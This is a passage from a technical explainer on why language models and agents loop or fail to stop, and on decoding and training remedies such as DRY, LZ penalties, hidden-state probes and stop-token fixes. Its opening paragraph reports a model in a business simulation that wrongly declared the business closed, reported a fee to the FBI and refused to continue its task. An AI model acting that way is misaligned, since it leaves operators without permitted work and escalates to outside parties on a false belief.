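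In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed, although the simulation had no way to close it. The daily fee continued, and the model reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The program kept prompting it to continue its mission, and the model kept replying that there was no longer a business to run. The false belief came from the model, but the program contributed by sending the same prompt whatever the reply. Such collapses had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause.

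Newer models earn much more. On a second version of the test, which covers a simulated year and also starts with $500, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in early 2026. This suggests total collapse has become less common. But the score measures only money, so we can't tell from it how often an agent went round in circles for a week and then recovered.

Long tasks are hard partly because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct steps in a row is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, that falls to a half after 69 steps. In a 2025 study of long tasks, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up a few words and add their numbers to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They then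 planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and showed that the steps aren't independent.

The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made later. The researchers planted the errors, so differences in problem difficulty can't fully explain this. Larger models were also affected, but reasoning models mostly weren't, perhaps because they work through each turn afresh instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers.

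This seems related to self-reinforcement, except that the model continues a record of poor work instead of a repeated sentence. It makes stalls more likely. An agent that misreads an error message at step 20 may misread the next one too, and each wrong diagnosis in the context makes another more likely. But an agent could also make a different mistake each time and go wrong without going in circles.

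### Loops between agents

When several agents share a task, they can get stuck even if each behaves sensibly. In a *deadlock*, each agent waits for another to act first. For example, if one agent waits for the tests before writing a program, and another waits for the program before writing the tests, neither can start. A deadlocked system may produce no text at all. It is a stall, in the sense of acting without progress, only if the software running the agents keeps waking them to check whether they are ready.

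In *endless deferral*, which computer scientists call livelock, everybody keeps acting without making progress. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step left, then both step right, and so on. Agents can do the same with decisions. One asks the other to choose a title, and the other replies that it would be happy with whatever the first prefers. Each reply is polite, relevant and newly worded.

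Both problems require some symmetry or circularity in how the agents depend on each other, and they can occur even when no single message is faulty. If the two people in the corridor follow the same rule and move at the same time, they will block each other forever. They get past if one is faster, if one chooses at random, or if a rule gives one of them priority.

*Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) describes an early test in which agents had to reach their destinations on a grid without colliding. The models never broke the rule that an agent may only move to a neighbouring cell. They failed almost entirely by taking too many steps. In 77% of the failures, the agents had begun to oscillate in one area of the map, and the rest were very long detours. An agent can oscillate without another in its way, so the 77% isn't a rate of livelock.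 The models dated from 2023 or so and had no external memory or planning tools, so current models may well do better.

The code that runs agents often allows such loops. In 13 of the projects that Hou and colleagues studied, agents could talk to each other with no limit on the number of turns. The researchers also cite a 2024 bug report about CrewAI, one of the eight frameworks, in which letting agents delegate work led to an infinite loop. If each of two agents rates the other as better suited to a task, they will keep passing it back and forth.

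*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that belong to different parties and keep their own private context. It argues that MAST's step repetition presupposes a shared process and so doesn't arise in this setting. That seems too strong, because an agent can repeat its own steps, as GLM did. Private contexts do prevent one agent from copying another's repeated steps from a common record. But they also make it harder for anybody to see that a request has gone round in a circle, since no agent has the whole history. The paper lists other failures for these teams, including requests sent to the wrong party and agents that submit their work while a request is still unanswered.

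### Would a perfect text generator stall?

The mechanisms behind text loops probably contribute to some stalls. By the hundredth repetition, GLM's context contained a hundred copies of the same query and result, and models readily continue such patterns. The explanation for loops in reasoning models also fits. Running the query again is always possible and looks much the same in every task, whereas the right next step (asking for a different tool, splitting the query into smaller ones, reporting failure) depends on the problem. A small, persistent preference for the familiar action is then enough to make the model choose it every time.

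But tool results can also weaken the pattern. The measurements of self-reinforcement used copies of a sentence with nothing between them. If a tool's output contains the time, a changing error code or a few new rows, the copies in the agent's context are no longer exact, and the model has something else to respond to.

To measure how much copying contributes, one could stop a stalled run after 40 identical queries and continue it from two contexts containing the same facts. One would contain the full record, and the other a single copy of the query and its result, with a note that the agent had run it 40 times and always got the same answer. If the model kept repeating the query only with the full record, copying would be the main cause. If it repeated the query in both cases, it would be failing to draw a conclusion from plainly stated facts.

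Now imagine a perfect text generator, meaning a model that never repeats something merely because it has appeared before and always chooses the most sensible action given the text in its context. Some stalls would disappear:

| Situation | Would the stall continue? |
|---|---|
| A tool keeps returning the same 20 rows | No. The model would try another approach or report the limit |
| A formatting tool keeps failing on an empty record | No, as long as the model can skip the record or ask for help |
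| The program deletes old messages, including the record of failed attempts | Yes, unless the model has kept notes elsewhere |
| A faulty check rejects every correct plan, and the program discards the reason | Yes. The program requests another plan each time |
| Two identical agents defer to each other at the same moment | Yes, if nothing distinguishes them and their choices involve no randomness |

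Deleting old messages can make an agent repeat fixes that have already failed. Suppose an agent has three possible fixes for a bug, each takes four messages to try, and the program keeps only the last eight messages. After the third fix fails, the context contains the second and third attempts but not the first. The first fix now looks like the only one the agent hasn't tried, so trying it is sensible. Four messages later, the second looks untried. The Qwen3-4B agent that kept setting itself the same task was in a similar position, because it began every run with an empty short-term memory.

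For the same reason, a step limit can end such a run but can't make it succeed. The agent needs information about what it has already tried, and in this example better writing or reasoning would not provide it.

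## Can a loop be detected and broken while the model is writing?

To detect or break a loop, the program that runs a model can change the scores it uses to pick each token, monitor the model's internal activity, or edit the stored context that the model draws on.

### Lowering the scores of repeated tokens

The simplest remedies lower the score of any token that has already appeared. Suppose token *i* has score *zᵢ* and has appeared *cᵢ* times:

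| Remedy | New score |
|---|---|
| Repetition penalty (*ρ* > 1) | *zᵢ*/*ρ* if *zᵢ* is positive, *ρzᵢ* if it is negative |
| Presence penalty | *zᵢ* − *β* |
| Frequency penalty | *zᵢ* − *αcᵢ* |
| *n*-gram blocking | −∞ if the token would complete an *n*-gram already in the text |
| DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") | *zᵢ* − *λbᵐ⁻ᵃ* if *m* is at least *a* |

DRY penalises a token only if it would continue a copy of earlier text. For each such token, the program finds the longest stretch at the end of the text that also occurs earlier, followed by that token. The length of this stretch is *m*. The usual settings are *λ* = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2.

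Suppose a model has written "Turn left at the bank. Turn left at the", where each word or full stop is one token. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the score of "bank" by 0.5 points because the word has appeared once. DRY lowers it by 0.8 × 1.75² = 2.45 points because the last four tokens also came right before "bank" the first time.

| Next token | Score | Probability | With frequency penalty | With DRY |
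|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 5 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| church | 3 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| school | 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The gap between the two penalties widens with each copy. After three full copies and the start of a fourth, the frequency penalty on "bank" is 1.5 points, while DRY's penalty is about 2,000 points because the match is now 16 tokens long.

As Chen and Wang point out, the strength of the repetition penalty depends on where zero happens to fall in a model's scores. This is a flaw because adding the same number to every score alters the penalty but leaves the probabilities unchanged. With *ρ* at 1.2, a token with a score of 5 loses 0.83 points. If every score were 6 points lower, the same token would have a score of −1 and lose only 0.2.

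All of these remedies can damage text that should repeat. A Python program may need the word "self" 100 times, and by then a frequency penalty of 0.5 has lowered the word's score by 50 points. Blocking repeated 3-grams means that a model can write "Gabriel García Márquez" only once, and that no two rows of a table can share a run of three tokens. DRY does less damage to short names, but it still penalizes long ones heavily. The second time a model writes "United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change", the last word's score drops by 7.5 points, which divides its odds by about 1,800.

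Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to a frequency penalty because they write so much. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report that QwQ-32B, under greedy decoding with a penalty of 0.3, repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then started repeating another. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that a frequency penalty cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 91% to 44%. They consider all the standard penalties too unpredictable to use, but that seems harsh on the presence penalty, which lowered the score by at most one point on any of their four tests and raised it on two.

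DRY protects formatting with *sequence breakers*, which are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match can't extend across a breaker, and a breaker never receives a penalty. *Don't Repeat Yourself*, whose lead author invented DRY, reports that in three small models the method cut the share of tokens that extended an earlier match of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. With a placebo that changed the scores equally often but ignored matches, the share was 12.1%.

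That measure counts the event that DRY penalises, so some reduction was almost guaranteed. Human ratings are more informative. In blind comparisons, raters judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of cases and worse in 7%. They preferred DRY's formatting to that of a repetition penalty in 64% of cases and preferred the repetition penalty's in 8%. Several complained that the repetition penalty broke bulleted lists or got speakers' names wrong.

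The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the same paper's tests, Llama-3-70B lost no accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points on mathematics in two smaller models. The largest loss was on MATH-500, where Qwen3-4B fell from 83.0% to 68.8%. Mathematical solutions constantly reuse the same expressions, and DRY makes a model more likely to change them. In one case, Qwen derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2) but gave (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2) as its answer.

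DRY hurt copying even more. On ten tasks that required the same long note in every record of a table or file, both models scored zero with DRY. They inserted extra spaces into later copies, so the copies no longer matched.

### When a penalty can't unlock a loop

Top-p sampling leaves the looping token as the only choice once its probability reaches the threshold. Other truncation methods, such as min-p sampling, can do the same. Min-p keeps only tokens that are at least a set fraction as probable as the most probable token. If that fraction is 0.1, the looping token is the only choice when it is more than ten times as probable as any other token.

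Raising the temperature may not break a loop. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, removes unlikely tokens before it applies the temperature. If only one token is left, it has a probability of 1 at any temperature.

Penalizing the looping token can let the model leave a loop, but Chen and Wang proved that a penalty with a fixed maximum can't always do so. If *q* is the token's probability before the penalty, its log-odds are ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and a penalty of *D* lowers them by *D*. With top-p at 0.9 and no penalty, a position locks, leaving only the looping token to choose, when the log-odds reach ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With the penalty, the original log-odds must reach 2.2 + *D*, which raises the locking value of *q* from 0.9 to 0.961 for a penalty of 1 and to 0.9945 for a penalty of 3.

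A presence penalty often only delays the lock into repetition, because a typical token's log-odds were between 6 and 18 after 200 copies. With a penalty of 1, between 77% and 100% of the test passages still locked in ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested.

A frequency penalty grows with each copy of the loop, but many programs count only the last 64 tokens. In a 20-token loop, a word that occurs once per copy can appear at most four times in that window, so a penalty of 0.5 per occurrence never exceeds 2 points. When the penalty counted over the whole text, no passage was still stuck in a loop at the end of the test, but counting over a long span can make normal output less complete. With a penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the items that structured prompts asked for, down from 66%.

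DRY's penalty grows exponentially, which ought to be enough for any loop. But because matches stop at sequence breakers, a loop that contains breakers has a maximum penalty too. If the longest stretch without a breaker has *g* tokens, the maximum is

*λbᵍ⁻¹⁻ᵃ*.

Suppose the model repeats "Turn left at the bank." on separate lines. There are six tokens between line breaks, so the maximum penalty is 0.8 × 1.75³, or about 4.3 points, however many lines the model has written. The penalty on "bank" stays at 2.45, and the line break gets none.

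Chen and Wang tested this blind spot by inserting a colon after every few tokens of ordinary sentences. Among passages that locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked with DRY when there was a colon every six tokens, but only 1 in 415 did when there was one every eight. When they used semicolons instead, which aren't breakers, DRY unlocked every passage. Because the sentences were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the breakers caused DRY to fail. In text that six models generated freely, all 199 loops that survived DRY had seven tokens or fewer between breakers.

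This matters because structured formats such as JSON are full of colons, quotation marks and line breaks, and models loop more in structured output than in prose. Removing the breakers eliminated the loops but cut the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% for Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chen and Wang solve this by counting copies instead. Whenever the last 24 tokens have occurred before, the program counts how many times each token followed them. A token with a count *c* of at least 2 loses 0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻² points, so counts of 2 to 5 give penalties of 0.8, 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. Breakers don't affect the count.

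Five models wrote 1,800 structured outputs under each setting. With default sampling, 319 outputs looped until the length limit, compared with 150 with DRY and 0 with DRY plus the count penalty. The count penalty alone left one such loop and kept mathematical accuracy normal, so it looks like the better choice for reasoning. It still interferes with copying. In 160 attempts at requested repetition, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times with default sampling, 76 times with the count penalty and 29 times with DRY.

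### Using compression to choose the penalty

Ginart and colleagues use Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind zip files, to decide which tokens to penalise. Before each token, their program calculates how many bits each candidate would add to the compressed text, leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate:

- log₂ *V* bits for a token that doesn't appear in the recent window, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary
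- log₂ *δ* bits for a token that appears at a distance of *δ* tokens but doesn't extend a match
- log₂(1 + (*d* − *l* − 1)/(*ld*)) − 1 bits for a token that extends a match of length *l* at distance *d*.

The program multiplies the result by 0.15 and adds it to the token's score. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token that is new to the window gains about 2.5 points. One that appeared 16 tokens earlier gains 0.6, and one that extends a match gains nothing or loses up to 0.15. Unlike an ordinary frequency penalty, this one weakens as the earlier occurrence gets further away, so common words don't become steadily harder to use.

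Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on AIME and on GPQA's science questions, with up to 24,000 tokens per response. The LZ penalty reduced severe repetition to practically zero, even under greedy decoding, without lowering benchmark scores. With the repetition penalty, severe repetition still occurred at rates of up to about 4% at low temperatures. The LZ penalty slowed generation by 0.55% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.03% in one with 32 billion.

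By Chen and Wang's argument, though, this penalty also has a maximum. The penalties on a new token and a looping one can differ by at most 18 bits, or 2.7 points. At the top-p of 0.95 used in these tests, a position could still lock once the looping token's probability passed about 0.9965. The good results suggest that the penalty usually diverts a model before a loop becomes that strong, but it may be less effective against an established loop.

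Ginart and colleagues found that a penalty strength of 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high, so the margin is narrow and other models may need careful tuning. The window covers only about 500 tokens, so a loop with a longer cycle could escape the penalty.

### Reading a loop from the hidden states

Penalties compare tokens, so they can't detect when a model repeats an idea in new words. A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, may make it possible to detect loops earlier or to detect more kinds of loops.

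Xie and colleagues split reasoning into paragraphs and called a paragraph "word salad" if an embedding model rated it at least 0.99 similar to an earlier one. Comparing every pair of paragraphs would be too slow during generation. Instead, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state *h* at a paragraph break and calculates the probability of a loop:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

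To train the weights *w* and *b*, the researchers collected 1,000 reasoning traces from each model and found where sustained repetition began. They labelled every paragraph after that point as part of the loop, whether or not it was a copy. During generation, the program intervenes when two consecutive long paragraphs, or five short ones, each have a loop probability above 0.5. It deletes the latest paragraph, adds a sentence about focusing on the core problem and lets the model continue for a limited number of tokens.

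For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe classified between 88% and 94% of paragraphs correctly in seven of eight tests, and 78% in the eighth, which was AIME at a temperature of 0.6. Under greedy decoding, the method shortened the output of three small models by 25% to 57%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. At a temperature of 0.6, which is closer to normal use for these models, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to 27%.

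The evidence shows that a classifier can detect the loop from the hidden states, but it doesn't establish that the models waste tokens "self-knowingly", as the paper's subtitle says. Hidden states depend on the preceding text, so it would be surprising if hundreds of near-identical paragraphs left no trace in them. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses this information to choose the next token, or whether it can report that it is looping.

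In one example, the model kept asking why adding 6,270 and 3,737 in steps gave 9,997 instead of 10,007. The probe gave an early version of this question a probability of almost zero, and a near-copy 46 paragraphs later only 0.00004. By paragraph 430, the probability was 1.000. The probe can therefore detect loops whose wording varies a little, but perhaps only after many repetitions.

### Adding up weak signals

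Duan and colleagues try to raise the alarm earlier, during the semantic loop that often comes before a verbatim one. They score each sentence with their classifier for looping and normal states, and combine the scores of successive sentences. If *xᵢ* is the score of sentence *i* and *r* is the average score in normal reasoning, the cumulative sum is

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ₋₁* + *xᵢ* − *r*).

An alarm sounds when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. In this invented example, *r* is −1, the threshold is 2.5 and the sum has to exceed it three times running:

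| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *x* | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* − *r* | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum *S* | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The high score at sentence 2 has no lasting effect because the next score is low. From sentence 4 on, moderately high scores add up until they trigger the alarm at sentence 7.

On eight reasoning models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the verbatim repetition began, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of responses that didn't loop. Raising the alarm the first time the sum crossed the threshold caught more loops but increased the false alarm rate to between 40% and 62%.

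Duan and colleagues describe their false alarm rate as low, but loops and normal responses were equally common in their test. If only 50 of 1,000 responses looped, a detector with the rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (74% caught, 24% false alarms) would catch 37 loops and interrupt 228 normal responses. About one alarm in seven would be correct. The normal responses in the test came from problems chosen to provoke loops, and easier problems might cause fewer false alarms.

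### Removing the loop from the stored context

A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that attention can use them at every step without the model recomputing them. LoopGuard, which Xu and colleagues published in April 2026, removes a loop from this cache without changing the text already written.

LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few different tokens, high compressibility, and a run of tokens that each had a probability above 0.9. It intervenes when at least two are present and there is evidence that the repetition is persisting. The model then continues from a reduced context containing the first 32 tokens (which usually contain instructions), a sparse sample of the distant text, and some recent tokens from outside the repeated part. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps even less of the recent text.

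In tests on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with prompts designed to cause loops, the loop rate fell from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. Most responses needed three to five interventions. Pruning the cache regularly, without waiting for a loop, still left a loop rate of 80%, so it matters when tokens are pruned and which ones. These results support the idea that attention to recent copies sustains a loop, for which Duan and colleagues had only correlational evidence.

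The size of the improvement is less certain because LoopGuard detects loops with the same diversity and compression thresholds that Xu and colleagues used to count them. They also didn't count a response as a loop if it ended well before the length limit. They didn't report whether the repaired outputs did what the prompts asked, though accuracy held up on a separate set of questions about long documents.

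### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Extra time | False alarms | Semantic loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalties | Token scores | Very little | Affect every reused token | No |
| DRY | Token scores | Under 3% | Frequent in mathematics and copying | No |
| Count penalty | Token scores | About 5% on top of DRY | Would act on 5–38% of loop-free outputs | No |
| LZ penalty | Token scores | Under 1% | No loss on two benchmarks | No |
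| Word Salad Chopper | Hidden states and a probe for each model | At most about 0.4% | Probe wrong on 6–22% of paragraphs | Some |
| Cumulative sum | Hidden states and a classifier for each model | Unknown, probably small | 24–34% of normal responses | Yes, its main purpose |
| LoopGuard | KV cache | Small by calculation | Unknown for ordinary text | Mostly not |

Someone using a closed model through a company's service can apply only the penalties the company offers, if any, but can still watch the text as it arrives and stop it when it repeats. The other methods require control of the software that runs the model, and the probes must also be retrained for each model.

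Suppressing exact copies can also hide a semantic loop. When Chen and Wang added the count penalty to DRY, repetition fell overall, but some of Qwen3-4B's loops continued in different words. The share of its structured outputs that had no verbatim loop but were mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%.

For ordinary reasoning, the LZ penalty or the count penalty without DRY seems a sensible default, with a check on the text as a backup. Structured output needs a penalty that works across line breaks and colons. The program should turn penalties off when a user asks for exact copying. On present evidence, a cumulative-sum alarm is too unreliable to end a response alone, but it could trigger a closer check, such as comparing the meaning of recent paragraphs.

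### After the alarm

Cutting off the output takes the least computation. This works well for a list that has run out of correct entries, because the program can keep the good part and mark the list as incomplete. It is riskier for reasoning. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 90% of GSM8K problems correctly when left alone, but only 78% when Xie and colleagues cut it off at the detected loop. More than a tenth of the responses would therefore have reached the right answer after the loop was detected. Letting the model continue after the added sentence restored accuracy to 90%.

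Resampling from an earlier point makes more sense when the reasoning has gone wrong, provided the program goes back far enough. In the eight-digit problem described earlier, the teacher model could recover from the first contradiction but not from inside the later loop. Word Salad Chopper deletes only the last paragraph, which leaves most of the confused text in place, and some of its responses looped again. A program that tracks a cumulative sum could restart from the last sentence at which the sum was zero (sentence 1 in the example above). The program also has to change something, such as the temperature or the prompt, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same loop again.

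Asking a looping model for an answer usually makes it finish. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction like "Conclude now and provide the answer" into responses with statement loops. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases when the instruction came after three repetitions, and in 88% when it followed an early alarm. But they didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a model that couldn't find the next step may guess. It would be better to restart once or twice first, then ask for an answer while letting the model report that it couldn't solve the problem.

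## How are models trained to stop?

The methods in the previous section intervene while a model writes. Training can instead change the model's probabilities, including its probability of stopping. The stop token is an ordinary entry in the model's vocabulary. It appears at the end of documents and answers in the training data, so the model learns to predict it there, just as it learns to predict "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is". Whether an output ends depends on how probable the stop token is at each step and whether the program can pick it.

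### How much probability is enough?

Suppose the stop token has a probability of at least ε at every step, whatever the model has written so far. The chance that the output is still going after *n* steps is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero, so the output is certain to end. The average number of steps is at most

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.001, outputs average at most 1,000 tokens, and fewer than 1% run past 5,000.

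A stop probability that keeps shrinking may not be enough, even if it never reaches zero. Suppose it is 1/(*t* + 1)² at step *t*, which gives 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The chance of getting through the first *n* steps without stopping is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)²) = (*n* + 2) / (2(*n* + 1)).

The chance that a run is still going is 3/4 after one step and 2/3 after two, and it approaches 1/2, so half of all runs continue forever. If the stop probability is 1/(*t* + 1) instead, the chance of getting through *n* steps is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero. Every run then ends, but the average length is infinite because a few runs are enormously long.

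*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. When a program samples from the full distribution, its output is certain to end if and only if the stop probabilities at each step add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. Each step's stop probability is an average over all the unfinished texts the model could have written by then. In the first example above, the stop probabilities add up to only about 0.64, so the output is not certain to end.

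Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can't fail in this way. Du and colleagues proved that a transformer's internal states stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, which keeps the stop probability above some minimum. But the proof doesn't establish how large that minimum is. If it is one in a billion, the proof guarantees only that outputs will average no more than a billion tokens.

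### Truncation can remove the stop token

The guarantee also assumes that the program samples from the full distribution. Suppose a model always gives "tick" a probability of 0.5, "tock" 0.46 and the stop token 0.04. Full sampling ends after 25 steps on average. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only "tick" and "tock", which add up to 0.96, so the output never ends. The program still chooses between the two words at random, so output can be endless without a locked loop like those described earlier.

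Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that output can continue forever under greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p sampling. They call these methods *incomplete* because they exclude some tokens at each step. Their proof uses a network that always ranks the stop token last. Incomplete methods therefore always exclude that token and the output never ends, although it is certain to end when each token is sampled from the full vocabulary.

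That only proves such a network can exist, so they also tested trained ones. They had two kinds of small recurrent network (an older design) continue sentences from Wikipedia, and counted how many outputs reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. None did under full sampling, but under greedy decoding 12% did for one kind of network and 1.5% for the other. For a small GPT-2 model, the limit was 500 tokens, and 38% of outputs reached it under greedy decoding.

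Their first remedy is to keep the stop token among the candidates at every step. In the example above, this restores its 4% chance. Rescaling the remaining probabilities can only raise the stop token's probability, so any model that is certain to end under full sampling is still certain to end. The remedy adds little computation, but it doesn't help greedy decoding, and the text may still repeat itself before it ends.

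The second remedy changes the model so that its stop probability can only rise. At each step, the model calculates a factor *s* between 0 and 1 − ε, and the stop probability is

*pₜ*(stop) = 1 − *s₀* × *s₁* × … × *sₜ*.

Even if every factor is as large as possible, the stop probability passes one half after about 0.69/ε steps, and greedy decoding must then pick the stop token. Welleck and colleagues set ε to 0.0025 for GPT-2, which forces outputs to end by about 277 tokens. The share of outputs that reached the limit fell from 38% to zero, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3, meaning the model got worse at predicting real text.

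One likely reason is that the design ties stopping to length. A good model of a novel should raise the probability of stopping at the end of a chapter, then make it very low again once the next chapter begins, but this model can't.

### How training loses the stop token

A normal model learns when to stop from examples. A 500-token answer contains 500 examples of what to write next but only one of when to stop, so a small error in preparing the data can badly impair how the model learns to stop.

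One such fault comes from fitting documents into a model's context window. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, explain that developers usually join all their documents into one long text, with a marker at the end of each, then cut the text into equal pieces. In their example, the window holds 8 tokens and five documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Cutting every 8 tokens splits three of them.

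The end markers are still there, but some are now in a different piece from the start of their document. Suppose an article introduced as a list of five tips is cut after the third. The second piece contains two tips and an end marker, so the model can't learn from it that the article ended because all five tips had been covered. Fine-tuning software that discards everything beyond a maximum length does more harm, because it removes the stop token from any example that is too long.

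Ding and colleagues instead pack whole documents into windows and split only those too long for one window. In the example, this splits one document instead of three. On real data, the method needed at most 0.01% more training sequences. Models trained this way did better at reading comprehension and less often contradicted the text they were given. The tests didn't cover stopping, so a benefit there is plausible but unproven.

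The second fault involves padding. Software trains on several examples at once and fills the shorter ones up to the same length with a padding token. The model shouldn't learn to write padding, so the software leaves it out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* guide explains. But if the padding token and the stop token are the same, the software may leave out the real stop token too:

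| | It | is | Lima | . | Stop | Padding | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | learned | learned | learned | learned | learned | ignored | ignored |
| Same token for both | learned | learned | learned | learned | ignored | ignored | ignored |

The model then learns to write the answer but not to end it. If it learned the stop token in earlier training, it might still stop sometimes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns developers to keep the two tokens different for this reason. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, found that Microsoft's Phi-4 used the same token for both and warned that fine-tuning it could cause endless output.

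A well-trained model can also fail to stop because of its settings. A correction to Phi-4's settings left only one token on its list of stop tokens. According to a request on the model's Hugging Face page, the model can then fail to stop after a correct answer, and restoring a second stop token would fix this. Developers can tell whether the settings or the training is at fault by checking the model's probabilities right after a finished answer. If a stop token is very likely but the output continues, the software is ignoring it. If no stop token is likely, the training is probably at fault.

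### Training against repetition

Other methods teach a model to avoid loops. In unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced, the model learns what not to write as well as what to write. At each step, the loss is

−log *P*(*xₜ*) − α Σ log(1 − *P*(*c*)),

where *xₜ* is the correct next token, the sum runs over every other token *c* that has already appeared, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 1, an earlier word adds 2.3 to the loss if the model wrongly gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if it gives it 0.1.

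This first stage uses only human text, so the model never trains on its own loops. In a second stage, the model generates 100 tokens after each prompt, and the loss penalises any token in a repeated phrase. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated 4-grams was 44% after standard training, 28% after the first stage and 6% after both, compared with 0.6% in human text. The second stage took only 1,500 training updates.

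A weakness of the first stage is that it penalises every earlier word, including names that an article needs to repeat. Xu and colleagues, who measured self-reinforcement, designed a narrower penalty called DITTO. They pick a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the context, and train the model to find each copy less likely than the one before. For token *l* of copy *n*, the loss is

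−log(1 − |*P*(*xₙ,ₗ*) − λ*P*(*xₙ₋₁,ₗ*)|).

With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest when the token is half as probable as it was in the previous copy. If its probability was 0.4 there, a model that now gives it 0.2 has a loss of zero, and one that gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.92. Each update treats the earlier probability as fixed, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing that instead. Half of the training uses these artificial loops and half uses normal text, so the model can still learn to repeat names and set phrases.

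Xu and colleagues compared the methods under greedy decoding:

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 |
| Unlikelihood, first stage | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 |
| Unlikelihood, both stages | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

Two-stage unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but its text often had little to do with the prompt, and human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. DITTO also reversed self-reinforcement, so each extra copy of a sentence made another copy less likely. With unlikelihood training, the probability still rose with each copy.

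Both studies measured repetition in continuations with a fixed length of 100 tokens, so neither shows that the models learned to stop. A model could avoid every loop and still keep generating new text when it should stop.

### Showing the model its own failures

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, did measure whether outputs ended. They trained small models to transcribe images of pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. For a page *x* with preferred output *y₊* and rejected output *y₋*, the loss is

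−log σ(β[log(*P*(*y₊*|*x*)/*P*₀(*y₊*|*x*)) − log(*P*(*y₋*|*x*)/*P*₀(*y₋*|*x*))]),

where *P*₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more probable, or the rejected one less probable, than it was at the start.

Four models transcribed each of 23,726 pages, and the researchers added a reference transcription for each page. The five versions of each page formed ten possible pairs, or 237,260 pairs in total. An AI judge scored the versions, and 49,170 pairs remained after filtering. The researchers kept looping outputs as rejected examples whenever possible.

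An output counted as a failure if it reached the token limit and contained repeated text. The test had 496 pages, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers of pages:

| Model | Failures after fine-tuning | Failures after DPO | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 to 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 to 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 to 0.906 |
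| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 to 0.793 |
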